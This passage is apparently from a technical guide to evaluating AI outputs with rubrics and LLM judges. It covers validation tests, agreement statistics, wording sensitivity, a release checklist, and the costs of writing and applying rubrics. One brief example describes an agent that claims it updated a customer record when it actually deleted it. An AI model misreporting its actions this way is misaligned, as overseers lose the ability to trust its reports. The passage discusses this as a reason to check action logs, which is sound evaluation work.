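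| Revised | 0.93, 0.93, 0.79 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.57 | 0.79 > 0.57 | Pass |

With the first draft, the judge only sometimes accepts that Note A's advice deals "properly" with the rent. Note B averages 0.90 and Note A averages 0.62, so the draft would have passed a test based on averages. It fails the best-worst test because a single scoring run could put the notes in the wrong order. With the revised rubric, the judge makes one mistake on each note, but neither is large enough to change the order.

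The test requires consistent scores, but a rubric can easily pass it for the wrong reason. A rubric that rewarded only length would produce the same scores in every run and would pass here because Note B is longer. A consistent rubric unrelated to quality has about a 50% chance of passing on one pair and a 1 in 32 chance on five independent pairs. In some of the pairs, the better output should be the shorter one. Otherwise, rewarding length will still help a rubric pass.

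The test also covers only the extremes. A rubric can separate an excellent note from a terrible one but fail to distinguish two decent ones, which is often the comparison a developer needs. The test is worth repeating with the expert's second and third choices, though close pairs will fail more often because experts are less sure of their order.

An omission is harder to detect when the expert and both outputs share it. If neither note mentions where the company must send the notice, and the lawyer doesn't think of it, the rubric will pass without a criterion about the address. The risk is greater when the expert wrote the rubric after reading the same two outputs, as in the clinical study, because the criteria may fit those outputs too closely. Testing the rubric on outputs its writer hasn't seen, and asking a second expert to choose between them, reduces both problems.

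### Comparing the judge with experts

To test the judge, an expert decides whether each output in a sample meets each criterion, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should come from the kinds of models the developer will score, including weak ones. A second expert should label part of the sample, because the developer can't expect the judge to agree with the first expert much more often than the second expert does.

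Suppose that the developer collects 300 verdicts with these results.

| | Judge says met | Judge says not met |
|---|---|---|
| Expert says met (240) | 228 | 12 |
| Expert says not met (60) | 18 | 42 |

The judge agrees with the expert 90% of the time, and kappa is 0.68. But it wrongly fails only 5% of the criteria that the outputs meet, while it wrongly passes 30% of those that they don't. If t is the true share of criteria met, the judge will on average report

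0.95t + 0.30(1 − t) = 0.30 + 0.65t

A model that really meets 80% of the criteria will appear to meet 82%, and one that meets 60% will appear to meet 69%, so a real difference of 20 points appears as 13. The developer can reverse the formula to correct the scores, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for both models.

Judges can also be consistently harsh or lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judge models with human scores for essays on a 1,000-point scale. Individual judges were off by 23 to 189 points, and the harshest and most lenient differed by 219. An offset measured with one rubric or language didn't necessarily apply to another. An offset matters little for a ranking in which one judge scores everything, but it matters a lot for a pass mark. Averaging several scores from the same judge doesn't correct the offset, because the average still includes it.

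Sometimes the judge doesn't have the evidence it needs. For example, an agent may report that it updated a customer's record when it actually deleted the record. *Claw-Eval* combines a judge with checks on logs of the agent's actions and on the files and other results the agent leaves behind. Ye and colleagues found that a plain judge model missed 44% of the safety violations that the full system detected, and 13% of the failures to recover from errors. They compared the judge with their own system instead of human labels, but a safety check that depends on an agent's actions still needs a record of them.

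### How many labels to collect

For independent verdicts, the 95% margin of error on an agreement rate p is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 90% of 300 verdicts agree, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09 ÷ 300) = 0.034, so the true agreement rate is probably between 86.6% and 93.4%. Halving the margin would take 1,200 verdicts.

Verdicts on the same output usually aren't independent. If a judge misunderstands a note, it may get several criteria wrong at once. When each output contributes m verdicts and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.1 and the 300 verdicts come from 15 notes with 20 criteria each, the margin rises from 3.4 to 5.8 points. If they come from 100 notes with three criteria each, it rises only to 3.7. So with a fixed number of labels, it is better to label a few criteria on many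 outputs, although reading more outputs takes the expert longer.

Overall agreement is also the easiest figure to estimate. In the example, the judge caught 42 of 60 failures, a rate with a margin of error of 11.6 percentage points. A developer who cares most about failures should include more outputs that are likely to fail. The overall agreement rate will then no longer represent ordinary outputs, so the developer should report the rates for met and unmet criteria separately.

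If each task has its own rubric, experts cannot label enough outputs to test the judge on every criterion. The developer can instead group similar criteria, such as those about dates, tone or the soundness of advice, and test the judge on each group. A judge that checks dates almost perfectly may be much worse at recognising sound legal advice, and an average over both groups would hide the difference.

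### How errors add up

If a judge is right on each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 20 verdicts right on a 20-criterion rubric only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Someone who reads the verdicts to find out what went wrong will therefore usually see at least one that is incorrect.

The total score is more reliable than the list of verdicts. If the criteria have equal weights, the standard error from the judge is

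√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 20) = 0.049

or about 5 points out of 100. Averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces this to about half a point, though errors that recur in every output, such as always accepting polite but useless advice, don't average out. The errors also pull scores slightly towards the middle. An output that meets all 20 criteria will score 95% on average, and one that meets none will score 5%.

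How the developer combines the verdicts therefore affects how accurate the judge needs to be. *OfficeTown* passes an output only if it meets every applicable required criterion. With 12 required criteria and the same 5% error rate, a flawless output would pass only 54% of the time. The method of combining verdicts can also reverse a ranking even when the verdicts are correct. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 50.7% of the OfficeTown tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 39.4%, but Terra had the higher weighted score, 76.1 compared with 67.5. The developer should decide which result matters before seeing the scores, then test the judge's accuracy on that result as well as on individual verdicts.

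### Sensitivity to wording

A judge should give the same verdict when a criterion is reworded without changing its meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* with judges that read a safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. The researchers rewrote the policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing phrases such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite kept the meaning.

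Judges sometimes change their verdicts on the same prompt, so the researchers first ran it three times. They then subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed between these runs from the rate at which they changed after a rewrite. For comparison, they also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change some verdicts.

| Judge | Changes between identical runs | Extra changes after equivalent rewrites | Extra changes after moving exceptions | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
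|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

In Weng and colleagues' test, the judges clearly followed the meaning of the policy, but the smaller ones were also affected by its wording. The lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. Equivalent rewrites raised the share of changed verdicts by at most 10.4 percentage points, for Gemini 3 Flash after changes to the sentence structure. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to real changes in the policy and can't tell the two apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, showed no extra changes under equivalent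 rewrites. About 31% of the verdicts it changed under those rewrites were on clear-cut cases, but these may be the same random variation that appears when the wording stays the same.

Even a few percent can matter when two models are close or a score is near a pass mark. The results may not carry over to other rubrics, since the study covered only safety policies with safe-or-unsafe verdicts. They didn't fully carry over even from one safety policy to another. GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive of the smaller judges to rewrites of the first policy and the most sensitive to rewrites of the second. A developer should therefore test the judge with their own rubric.

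Graded scales have a similar problem. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered the levels of rubrics while keeping their descriptions, for example making 1 the best grade instead of 5. After converting the grades back, the researchers found that agreement had dropped by more than 0.02, their threshold for a meaningful change, in 30 combinations of judge and test. Higher numbers should mean better work unless there is a good reason to number the levels differently.

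A judge may also rely too heavily on the criterion itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a classifier could predict verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. This doesn't prove bias, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. A more direct test is to have the judge grade a blank output, which should fail any criterion that requires a date or an apology.

One remedy is to lock the wording and the scoring procedure. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), a system that turned the rubric into a locked specification, then adjusted the distribution of scores, was less affected by reordering and paraphrasing than methods that used the rubric's text directly. But locking a rubric also preserves any poor wording, so the developer should test the wording first. Later edits need testing too. Chen and colleagues warn that small edits can shift a judge's preferences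 without visibly changing its overall benchmark results.

### Release checklist

The amount of testing should depend on what the score is for. A rubric for a quick internal comparison may need only the first three steps below, while one used to decide whether a model is safe to release needs all of them.

1. Give a second expert the prompt and the rubric, and ask them to look for the eight RIFT faults and for essential criteria with too little weight.
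2. Run the best-worst test on at least five pairs that the rubric's writer hasn't seen. Include some close pairs and some in which the better output is shorter.
3. Score a blank output and a bad answer written to earn full marks. Revise the rubric if either does well.
4. Check that the judge receives all the evidence it needs, such as source documents or a log of an agent's actions.
5. Collect about 300 expert verdicts, spread over as many outputs as the budget allows. Report agreement, kappa, false passes and false failures, with margins of error.
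6. Break these results down by type of criterion. Send any type on which the judge does badly to a person, or use code if possible.
7. Score the same outputs twice with the original wording and once with an equivalent rewrite. If the rewrite changes clearly more verdicts than the rerun does, reword the criteria involved or try another judge.
8. Set the pass mark, or the smallest difference between models that will count, before scoring the models under comparison. It should be larger than the error measured in the earlier steps.
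9. Freeze the criteria, weights, judge model and judge prompt as one version. Keep the labelled outputs with it, because a change of judge will require new tests.

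## What rubrics cost to write

A rubric can cost anything from a fraction of a cent to several thousand dollars to write. The price depends mostly on whether a person or a model writes it, how hard the task is and how much review the rubric gets. Published figures also depend on which hours the researchers count and what they divide them by, so a developer who copies one into a budget can easily be off by a factor of two.

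### A clinical study with logged hours

Some of the most detailed figures come from *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, the source of the best-worst test. The paper evaluates Hyperscribe, a program that turns recordings of medical appointments into entries in the patient's record. It used 823 cases, 736 from real appointments and 87 synthetic. The transcripts were mostly short, with a median of 419 words.

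For each case, two clinicians independently wrote rubrics. Each clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five versions of the note, and picked the best and the worst. They then wrote weighted criteria, either from scratch or from a starter rubric based on the case. The researchers accepted a rubric only if it passed the best-worst test.

Twenty clinicians created 5,797 rubrics in 919 hours of work over five months. About 3,100 passed the test (the paper gives 3,108 in its text and 3,060 in a table), and the researchers used 1,646 of them, two per case. They report an average of 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. They chose the $100 rate for the calculation, and the clinicians may have earned a different amount. The same 919 hours average about 9.5 minutes per rubric created, or 33.5 minutes per rubric used.

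| Hours divided by | Number | Minutes each | Cost each at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics created | 5,797 | 9.5 | $16 |
| Rubrics accepted | 3,108 | 17.7 | $30 |
| Rubrics used | 1,646 | 33.5 | $56 |
| Cases | 823 | 67.0 | $112 |

The $29.50 figure includes the cost of work on rubrics that failed the test, but it divides the total equally among all accepted rubrics, including more than 1,400 that the study never used. A developer who could use the extra rubrics might reasonably budget $30 per rubric, while one who needs exactly two per case, as this study did, should budget $56 for each.

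In a survey afterwards, the clinicians estimated a median of 18 minutes per case. The logged hours come to almost twice that for each rubric in use, perhaps because people forget the attempts that didn't work. Logged hours are therefore a safer basis for a budget than estimates.

These rubrics were also short, with a median of five criteria. Every rubric had to include one criterion about completeness and one about not repeating what was already in the patient's record, so a clinician typically had to think of only about three more.

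### What a two-cent rubric buys

The researchers also had o3, an OpenAI model, write one rubric for each case from the same materials. All 823 cost about $14, or $0.02 each. These rubrics did not have to pass the best-worst test, so they should be compared with a clinician's untested rubric, which still cost almost a thousand times as much, at $16.

To find out whether the cheap rubrics ranked notes as the clinicians' rubrics did, the researchers generated ten notes per case with each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. A judge model scored every note with all three rubrics for its case. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which, if there are no ties, is

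tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

A tau of 0.42, for example, means that two rubrics put 71% of the pairs in the same order.

| Version of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

On the first four versions, the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other better than with the model's. On the last three, the model's rubric agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. The researchers recommend using model-written rubrics for routine coverage and checking them against clinicians' rubrics.

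This is weaker evidence for the model's rubrics than it first appears. The notes' median score rose from 83% to 95% between versions 4 and 5, and at least a quarter of the later notes got full marks. When nearly all the notes are good, small differences decide their order, so any two rubrics tend to agree less. The researchers call this ceiling compression and accept that it explains part of the result. If we average the figures for each group of versions, about two thirds of the change came from clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other, and the rest came from the model's rubrics agreeing more with the clinicians'.

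The researchers attribute that last third to improvement in the model's rubrics. But o3 seems to have written only one rubric per case, which they used for all seven versions, so only the notes changed. It seems more likely that the model's rubrics happened to pick up the differences that remained between the later notes. The researchers also point out that two rubrics can rank notes alike while rewarding different things.

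The study isn't independent of the product. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, employs or contracts four of the nine authors and paid for the clinicians' work. The other five authors were among those clinicians.

Rubrics can be even cheaper in bulk. In *RubiCap* (2026), a project that trains models to describe pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote rubrics for 50,000 images for $110.75, or about a fifth of a cent each. But the rubrics drew on captions by GPT-5 and Gemini, which cost another $517.44. *RubiCap* compares the total of 1.3 cents per image with the $5 to $10 that a commercial human annotation costs, but that is the price of a caption, so the comparison doesn't show how much was saved on rubrics. Testing a generated rubric also costs extra. RubricCraft, for example, needed an average of 13.9 model requests per task.

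### Harder tasks and more review

A rubric can still take a lot of expert time when a model writes the first draft. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 120 tasks in which an AI agent edits a PowerPoint presentation. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 drafted the rubrics. Six experts each revised the drafts for two presentations, or 20 tasks, then exchanged rubrics for a second review. They had to fix more than 81% of the drafts. The work took about 150 hours, or 75 minutes per task, although 90 of the tasks would each take a person about five minutes at most.

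Code probably took up much of the time. Each rubric is a tree, like those in PaperBench, and each final item is a small program that inspects the edited file, sometimes with help from a model. In one task, the agent must replace the word "Liability" with "Debt" throughout a presentation. The draft only checked that "Liability" no longer appeared, so an agent that replaced nine instances out of ten would have scored zero. An expert rewrote the check to give proportional credit. Another draft was meant to check for a hyperlink, but its code couldn't detect one. The experts had to simulate attempts at different stages of completion to catch such faults.

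Gandhi and colleagues then tested the rubrics on 30 of the tasks. Their annotators made two to four attempts at each task and labelled how far each attempt got.

| Attempt | Share with a rubric score in the expected range |
|---|---|
| No progress | 100% |
| Some progress | 44% |
| Significant progress | 62% |
| Perfect | 89% |

The overall correlation was high (Kendall's tau of 0.77, adjusted for ties). The rubrics were good at recognising success and complete failure but much less reliable at awarding partial credit, which was one of the main reasons for writing them. The same annotators seem to have revised the rubrics and made the attempts, which may have inflated the result. But the team fixed the faults this test revealed, so the final rubrics may be somewhat better than the ones tested.

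Rubrics for professional reports take far longer to write. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 people with a relevant degree and work experience wrote 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. For each task, the writer spent 10 to 20 hours writing the prompt and 15 to 59 criteria, justifying every criterion, and grading three models' answers. At least one reviewer had to approve each stage, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement.

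*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most work per criterion. The benchmark tests systems that search the web and write long reports. Its 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria took more than 2,800 hours to produce, or about 28 hours per prompt and 65 minutes per criterion. One expert wrote each prompt and its rubric, a second gave feedback until both experts were satisfied, and a third reviewed the result. No model wrote any of the criteria. An "expert" here meant someone with a strong background in science or engineering who was familiar with the topic, not a specialist in it. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers.

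Sharma and colleagues give only a total number of hours, which may include grading. Nine annotators graded 303 reports averaging about 5,200 words. Reading all the reports once at 250 words a minute would take about 105 hours, and giving 7,779 verdicts at a minute each would take another 130. Even if the total includes this grading, most of the hours were probably spent on the prompts and rubrics.

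| Project | Typical task | Expert time | Criteria per rubric | Review | What the time leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | A note on a conversation of about 400 words | 18 minutes per accepted rubric, 34 per rubric used | Median of 5 | Automatic best-worst test | Preparing the cases, recruitment |
| Gandhi and colleagues | A slide edit that takes a person a few minutes | 75 minutes per rubric | A tree of coded checks | One revision, then a review by another expert | Choosing and rewording the tasks |
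| Wang and colleagues | A report of several pages | 10 to 20 hours, including the prompt and grading | Average of 31 | Approval at each stage | Reviewers' hours, recruitment |
| Sharma and colleagues | A report of about 1,800 to 7,500 words, depending on the system | 28 hours, including the prompt and possibly grading | Average of 26 | Feedback from one expert, final review by another | Possibly recruitment and management |

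At $100 an hour, these times come to $30 or $56 for a clinical rubric, $125 for a PowerPoint rubric, $1,000 to $2,000 for a ProfBench task and about $2,800 for a research prompt. A PaperBench rubric would cost more, since each one took many tens of hours.

The longer rubrics cost more partly because each criterion took longer to write. A clinical criterion took 4 to 7 minutes and a ProfBench criterion took 20 to 39, including its share of the other work. The clinicians could take most of their criteria from the transcript. One ProfBench criterion requires an answer to state that a titration needs 0.11938 litres of sodium hydroxide, give or take 0.001, so its writer had to solve the chemistry problem first.

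### What experts earn

Reports of expert pay mostly repeat the rates in job adverts. The table below draws on PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* and *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business news site Dagens PS. The last two report rates from Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers. The adverts cover AI training work in general, including writing difficult questions and correcting models' answers, so rates for rubric work may differ.

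| Field | Advertised rate per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | $400 | PYMNTS |
| Law at Mercor | $60 to $150 | Dagens PS |
| Medicine at Mercor | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
| Finance at Mercor | $60 to $180 | Dagens PS |
| Physics | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Poetry at Mercor | Up to $150 | Mint |
| Video work at Mercor | Up to $45 | Mint |

Mercor claims on its website that it pays experts an average of $111 an hour, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, puts the average at about $125. He also says that AI developers want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. These claims come from a company with an interest in attracting both experts and clients. In Mercor's summary of data from job sites, the average for all AI trainers is $31 an hour.

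Rates also vary greatly between recruiters. *The AI Training Rate Card*, by the job board AITraining.jobs, compares median advertised rates for work open to US residents in late 2026. In law, medicine and finance, these medians ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying company advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one.

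The $100 an hour in the clinical study is low compared with the pay in Mercor's adverts for doctors. At $250 an hour, the same work would cost $74 per accepted rubric and $140 per rubric in use.

A developer who hires experts through a company like Mercor also pays the company's share. None of these sources gives the hourly price that clients pay, but Mercor's own figures, reported by Dagens PS, allow a rough estimate. Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year, and its gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June. If both figures describe the same period, experts receive about 73% of what clients pay, and an hour that earns the expert $111 costs the client about $152. If Mercor pays out $4 million only on working days, the experts' share falls to 52% and the price rises to about $213. The two figures may also come from different months,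 so a developer should ask for a quote instead of relying on this estimate.

Workers don't always receive the advertised pay. Dagens PS describes complaints on Reddit about unpaid tests and interviews that didn't lead to work. One worker claimed that a company had closed their account over an accusation of cheating, which they denied, and left $3,000 of work unpaid. A Finnish broadcaster reported that a company was offering €26 an hour or more for labelling data in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3. These are individual accounts, some about simpler work than writing rubrics, and they don't show how common such problems are. But someone who does an hour of unpaid tests before four hours of work at $100 an hour earns only $80 an hour overall, and good experts may decide they have better options.

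### When faster work costs more

Half of the clinicians in the Hyperscribe study said they got faster with experience, and the other half said their times stayed the same. Those who got faster may have learned how to word criteria, or they may have started to reuse old criteria or skim the outputs. It's impossible to tell which from the hours alone. None of the four projects compared rubrics written under different time limits.

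If the lawyer had 15 minutes instead of an hour for the office lease rubric, she would probably still include the dates and the word limit, because both are in the prompt. But she might stop at something like her first draft, which had a vague criterion about the rent and none about proof of delivery. A reviewer who reads only the listed criteria may well approve it.

Rushed work can also cost more when the developer does notice the faults. For any batch of rubrics,

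time per accepted rubric = time per draft ÷ share of drafts accepted

The time per accepted rubric is the time per draft divided by the share of drafts accepted. In the clinical study, this is 9.5 ÷ 0.536 = 17.7 minutes. If another project cut the time per draft from 60 minutes to 40 but the share accepted fell from 80% to 50%, the time per accepted rubric would rise from 75 minutes to 80.

Paying a fixed fee per rubric can encourage rushing. A writer who receives $75 per rubric earns $50 an hour by spending 90 minutes on each one and $100 an hour by spending 45. Paying by the hour removes this incentive but rewards slow work, so companies monitor their contractors. According to Mint, Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to check that they aren't using AI to critique AI. A Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some of them doing so. If an expert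 secretly has a model write the criteria, the developer pays an expert's rate for roughly what a model could produce for two cents.

Using a model to write criteria, even openly, can make a rubric worse. Sharma and colleagues had a language model rewrite their criteria with extra qualifications and examples. Agreement between the best judge and human graders, measured by F1, fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. They suggest that the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. The short examples already in the original criteria did help, since removing them lowered agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. When time is limited, a brief example from the expert is more useful than a longer criterion from a model.

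### Costs that published figures leave out

Recruitment can be a large cost when each expert writes only a few rubrics. Wang and colleagues generally required a doctorate from one of the world's top 100 universities, two years at a well-known bank or consulting firm, or four years at another consulting firm. Candidates also had to pass an interview and a test. To keep the tasks varied, the researchers limited each person to five, and the average was about two. If finding, testing and training one person takes six hours, that adds about three hours to each task.

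Preparing the tasks also takes time. For the PowerPoint benchmark, an AI agent proposed 471 tasks. The six annotators cut the list to 120 and reworded more than 31% of those, apparently in addition to the 150 hours for the rubrics. In the clinical study, the team removed identifying details from 736 real cases, using software and manual review. The clinicians' 919 hours don't include this work.

Discarded work is easy to overlook because most projects report only the rubrics they kept. The clinicians discarded 72% of the rubrics they created. Writers may also have to redo the materials that accompany a task. The ProfBench writers collected supporting documents for their tasks, some hundreds of pages long. Early experiments showed that many models couldn't read that much at once, so the writers had to go back and cut every PDF to 20 pages or fewer.

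Finally, someone has to assign the work, answer questions, settle disagreements, check the hours and pay people. Some projects also need programmers. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, built a tool to compare presentations before and after an edit. A salaried team may treat this work as free, but an outside supplier will include it in the price.

Given these gaps, a developer can best estimate its budget by running a pilot on about ten of its own tasks. Everyone involved, including managers and reviewers, should log their hours separately for prompts, criteria, review and rework. The developer can then divide the total cost by the number of rubrics that pass the release tests and that it intends to use.

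## What rubrics cost to apply

After the one-time cost of writing a rubric, a developer pays to run the judge model each time the rubric is used. For an evaluation of a few hundred outputs, this usually costs far less than paying experts to write the rubric. Training costs more because the judge has to score thousands of rollouts.

### The formula

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, with one price for the text a model reads (input) and a higher one for the text it writes (output). The bill for a judge is

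cost = outputs × calls per output × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

where the token counts are for one call. The number of calls per output depends mainly on whether the judge scores the whole rubric at once or makes a separate call for each criterion.

Suppose a rubric has 10 criteria and the judge costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If each criterion gets its own call, a call might use 2,000 input tokens (the instructions, the prompt, the output being graded and one criterion) and 150 output tokens (a verdict and a short explanation). Each call then costs 0.55 cents, and all 10 cost 5.5 cents. A single call for the whole rubric might use 2,500 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, which costs 2 cents. The prices and token counts are assumptions, so a developer should replace them with current prices and counts from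 a few real calls.

| Set-up | 500 outputs | 20,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole rubric | $10.00 | $400 |
| One call per criterion | $27.50 | $1,100 |
| One call per criterion, with prompt caching | $12.11 | $484 |
| One call per criterion, with 600 reasoning tokens each | $57.50 | $2,300 |
| One call per criterion, with three judges | $82.50 | $3,300 |

Separate calls cost more because the judge reads the same output ten times, and input makes up 73% of their cost. In a single call, the judge's reply makes up 75% of the cost, so a developer can save most by asking for shorter replies. If the judge returned only the ten verdicts, in about 50 tokens, the fee for 500 outputs would fall from $10 to $2.75, but the developer would lose the explanations that help to find faults in the rubric.

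Prompt caching mostly helps when each criterion is graded in a separate call. The provider charges less for the opening part of a request if it has recently processed the same text. The table assumes that 1,900 of the 2,000 input tokens are the same in all ten calls and cost a tenth of the normal price after the first call. Wang and colleagues estimate that caching can cut the bill by up to 90% when most of it is for input. The criterion has to come last in the prompt, because the discount usually stops at the first difference between two requests. If all ten calls are sent at the same moment, the provider may charge full price for each, since none has finished before the others start.

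*Autorubric* can also store the judge's replies, so a developer who reruns an evaluation doesn't pay for the same verdict twice. Storage should be off when the developer is testing the judge's consistency, because reusing replies would make the judge look perfectly consistent.

### One call or many

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation RAND published in April, tested whether more elaborate grading is more accurate. It compared five grading methods on four sets of work that experts had already graded: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, and 70 logs of AI agents that tried to order DNA from a supplier. The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, smaller versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

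The table shows GPT-4.1's average error, which is the distance between its score and the experts' score, scaled so that the four sets are comparable. Lower is better, and a dash means the researchers did not use the method on that set.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric: the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one score | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
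| Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items: the judge makes a yes/no call for each item | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation: software searches for better instructions | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

Across all five judges, the single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of judge and task, and tied for the lowest in one more. Dev and colleagues suggest that rewriting the rubric sometimes added noise. They think decomposition and prompt optimisation did badly because both relied on graded examples written by a model, which probably differed from the real work. They therefore recommend the single rubric as the default.

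The headline reduction in error, 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing a stronger judge with a weaker one, both using a single rubric. It therefore measures the benefit of a better judge, not of a simpler method. The table's comparison between methods is better evidence for the simpler method.

The single rubric was also cheap to apply. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for $0.19, at July 2025 prices. A person without expertise took about five hours, which cost $300 at $60 an hour. GPT-4.1's essay scores were closer to the experts' scores than the non-experts' were. On biology there was no clear difference, though only three people graded each set. Dev and colleagues compare the single rubric's cost only with the cost of human grading, but most of the other methods need more calls or longer prompts.

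These results don't settle the question for a rubric of yes/no criteria. The experts gave each essay one overall mark from 1 to 6, which suits a judge that does the same. The decomposition test shows the risk of having a model split such a scale, but it provides little evidence about criteria that an expert wrote separately from the start.

The biology questions are a closer match, because each came with a list of 1 to 22 items worth a point each. On these, separate calls reduced the error of the three smaller judges, from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They slightly increased the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Small models may struggle to keep track of many criteria at once. With only 48 questions, though, most of these differences could be due to chance. On the DNA logs, separate calls were worse for all five judges.

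Rao and Callison-Burch use separate calls, as do Wang and colleagues, but neither team's main experiments compare them with single calls, so their choice doesn't contradict the RAND results. A developer with a strong judge and a short rubric can reasonably start with single calls. Separate calls are worth testing if the judge is small, the rubric is long, or the developer needs to rely on individual verdicts. A developer who already has expert labels from checking the judge can run this test at little expense.

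### Cheaper judges

Wang and colleagues had dozens of models judge the same reports from ProfBench, one criterion at a time. They scored each judge by its F1 agreement with human verdicts, minus a penalty for favouring some models' reports over others. For example, a judge that was 3 points too generous to one model's reports and 1 point too generous to another's had a penalty of 2 points.

| Judge | Agreement minus bias | Cost |
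|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 76.7 | $0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1 | $0.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mixed reasoning | 78.2 | $0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 73.4 | $1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 78.1 | $7.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.4 | $11.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2 | $41.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 70.9 | $62.64 |

These costs cover about half of the benchmark's 7,347 verdicts, at 2025 prices without caching discounts. The models are now dated, but the table shows that price is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at less than 2% of the cost.

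To get that result, Wang and colleagues had the model reason at length about physics, chemistry and style criteria, which often involve calculations or several steps, and only briefly about the rest. They chose this split after seeing results on the same data, so it would probably do slightly worse on new reports. With brief reasoning on every criterion, the model still scored 76.7.

They also saved tokens by leaving the original prompt out of each call. This works only when a criterion contains everything the judge needs. In the office lease rubric, a judge without the prompt couldn't tell whether a note had invented a clause number.

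A cheap judge may miss small differences between systems. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, ranked three research systems in the same order. Gemini cost five to six times less, but only Claude's verdicts showed a statistically significant gap between the top two systems.

With a judge this cheap, producing the outputs may cost more than judging them. Having o3 write 16 reports for each of 40 ProfBench tasks cost about $48. Wang and colleagues give that figure as the cost of running the benchmark with o3, but it seems to cover only the writing. Judging the 640 reports would take roughly 18,600 verdicts, which would cost about $4 with the mixed GPT-OSS-120B judge and $220 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judging costs more when the material is long, as in PaperBench, where the judge has to read so much code that each verdict costs about 16 cents.

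### Reasoning, rubrics and worked examples

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its verdict, and providers normally charge for these steps as output. A little reasoning is often worth its cost. On ProfBench, moving GPT-5 from minimal to low reasoning raised the cost from $7.29 to $11.58 and the score from 71.9 to 76.3. About three quarters of the gain in score came from lower bias between report writers rather than better agreement with people. High reasoning cost $30.34 and scored no better, at 76.0.

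*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning with other ways to improve a small judge. Three sizes of Qwen 3, an open model, chose the better answer in pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives averages across RewardBench's four categories for the largest of the three models, which has 4 billion parameters.

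| Addition to the basic prompt | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 1.0× |
| Several runs combined | 80.0% | 3.0× |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| A rubric | 84.0% | 1.3× |
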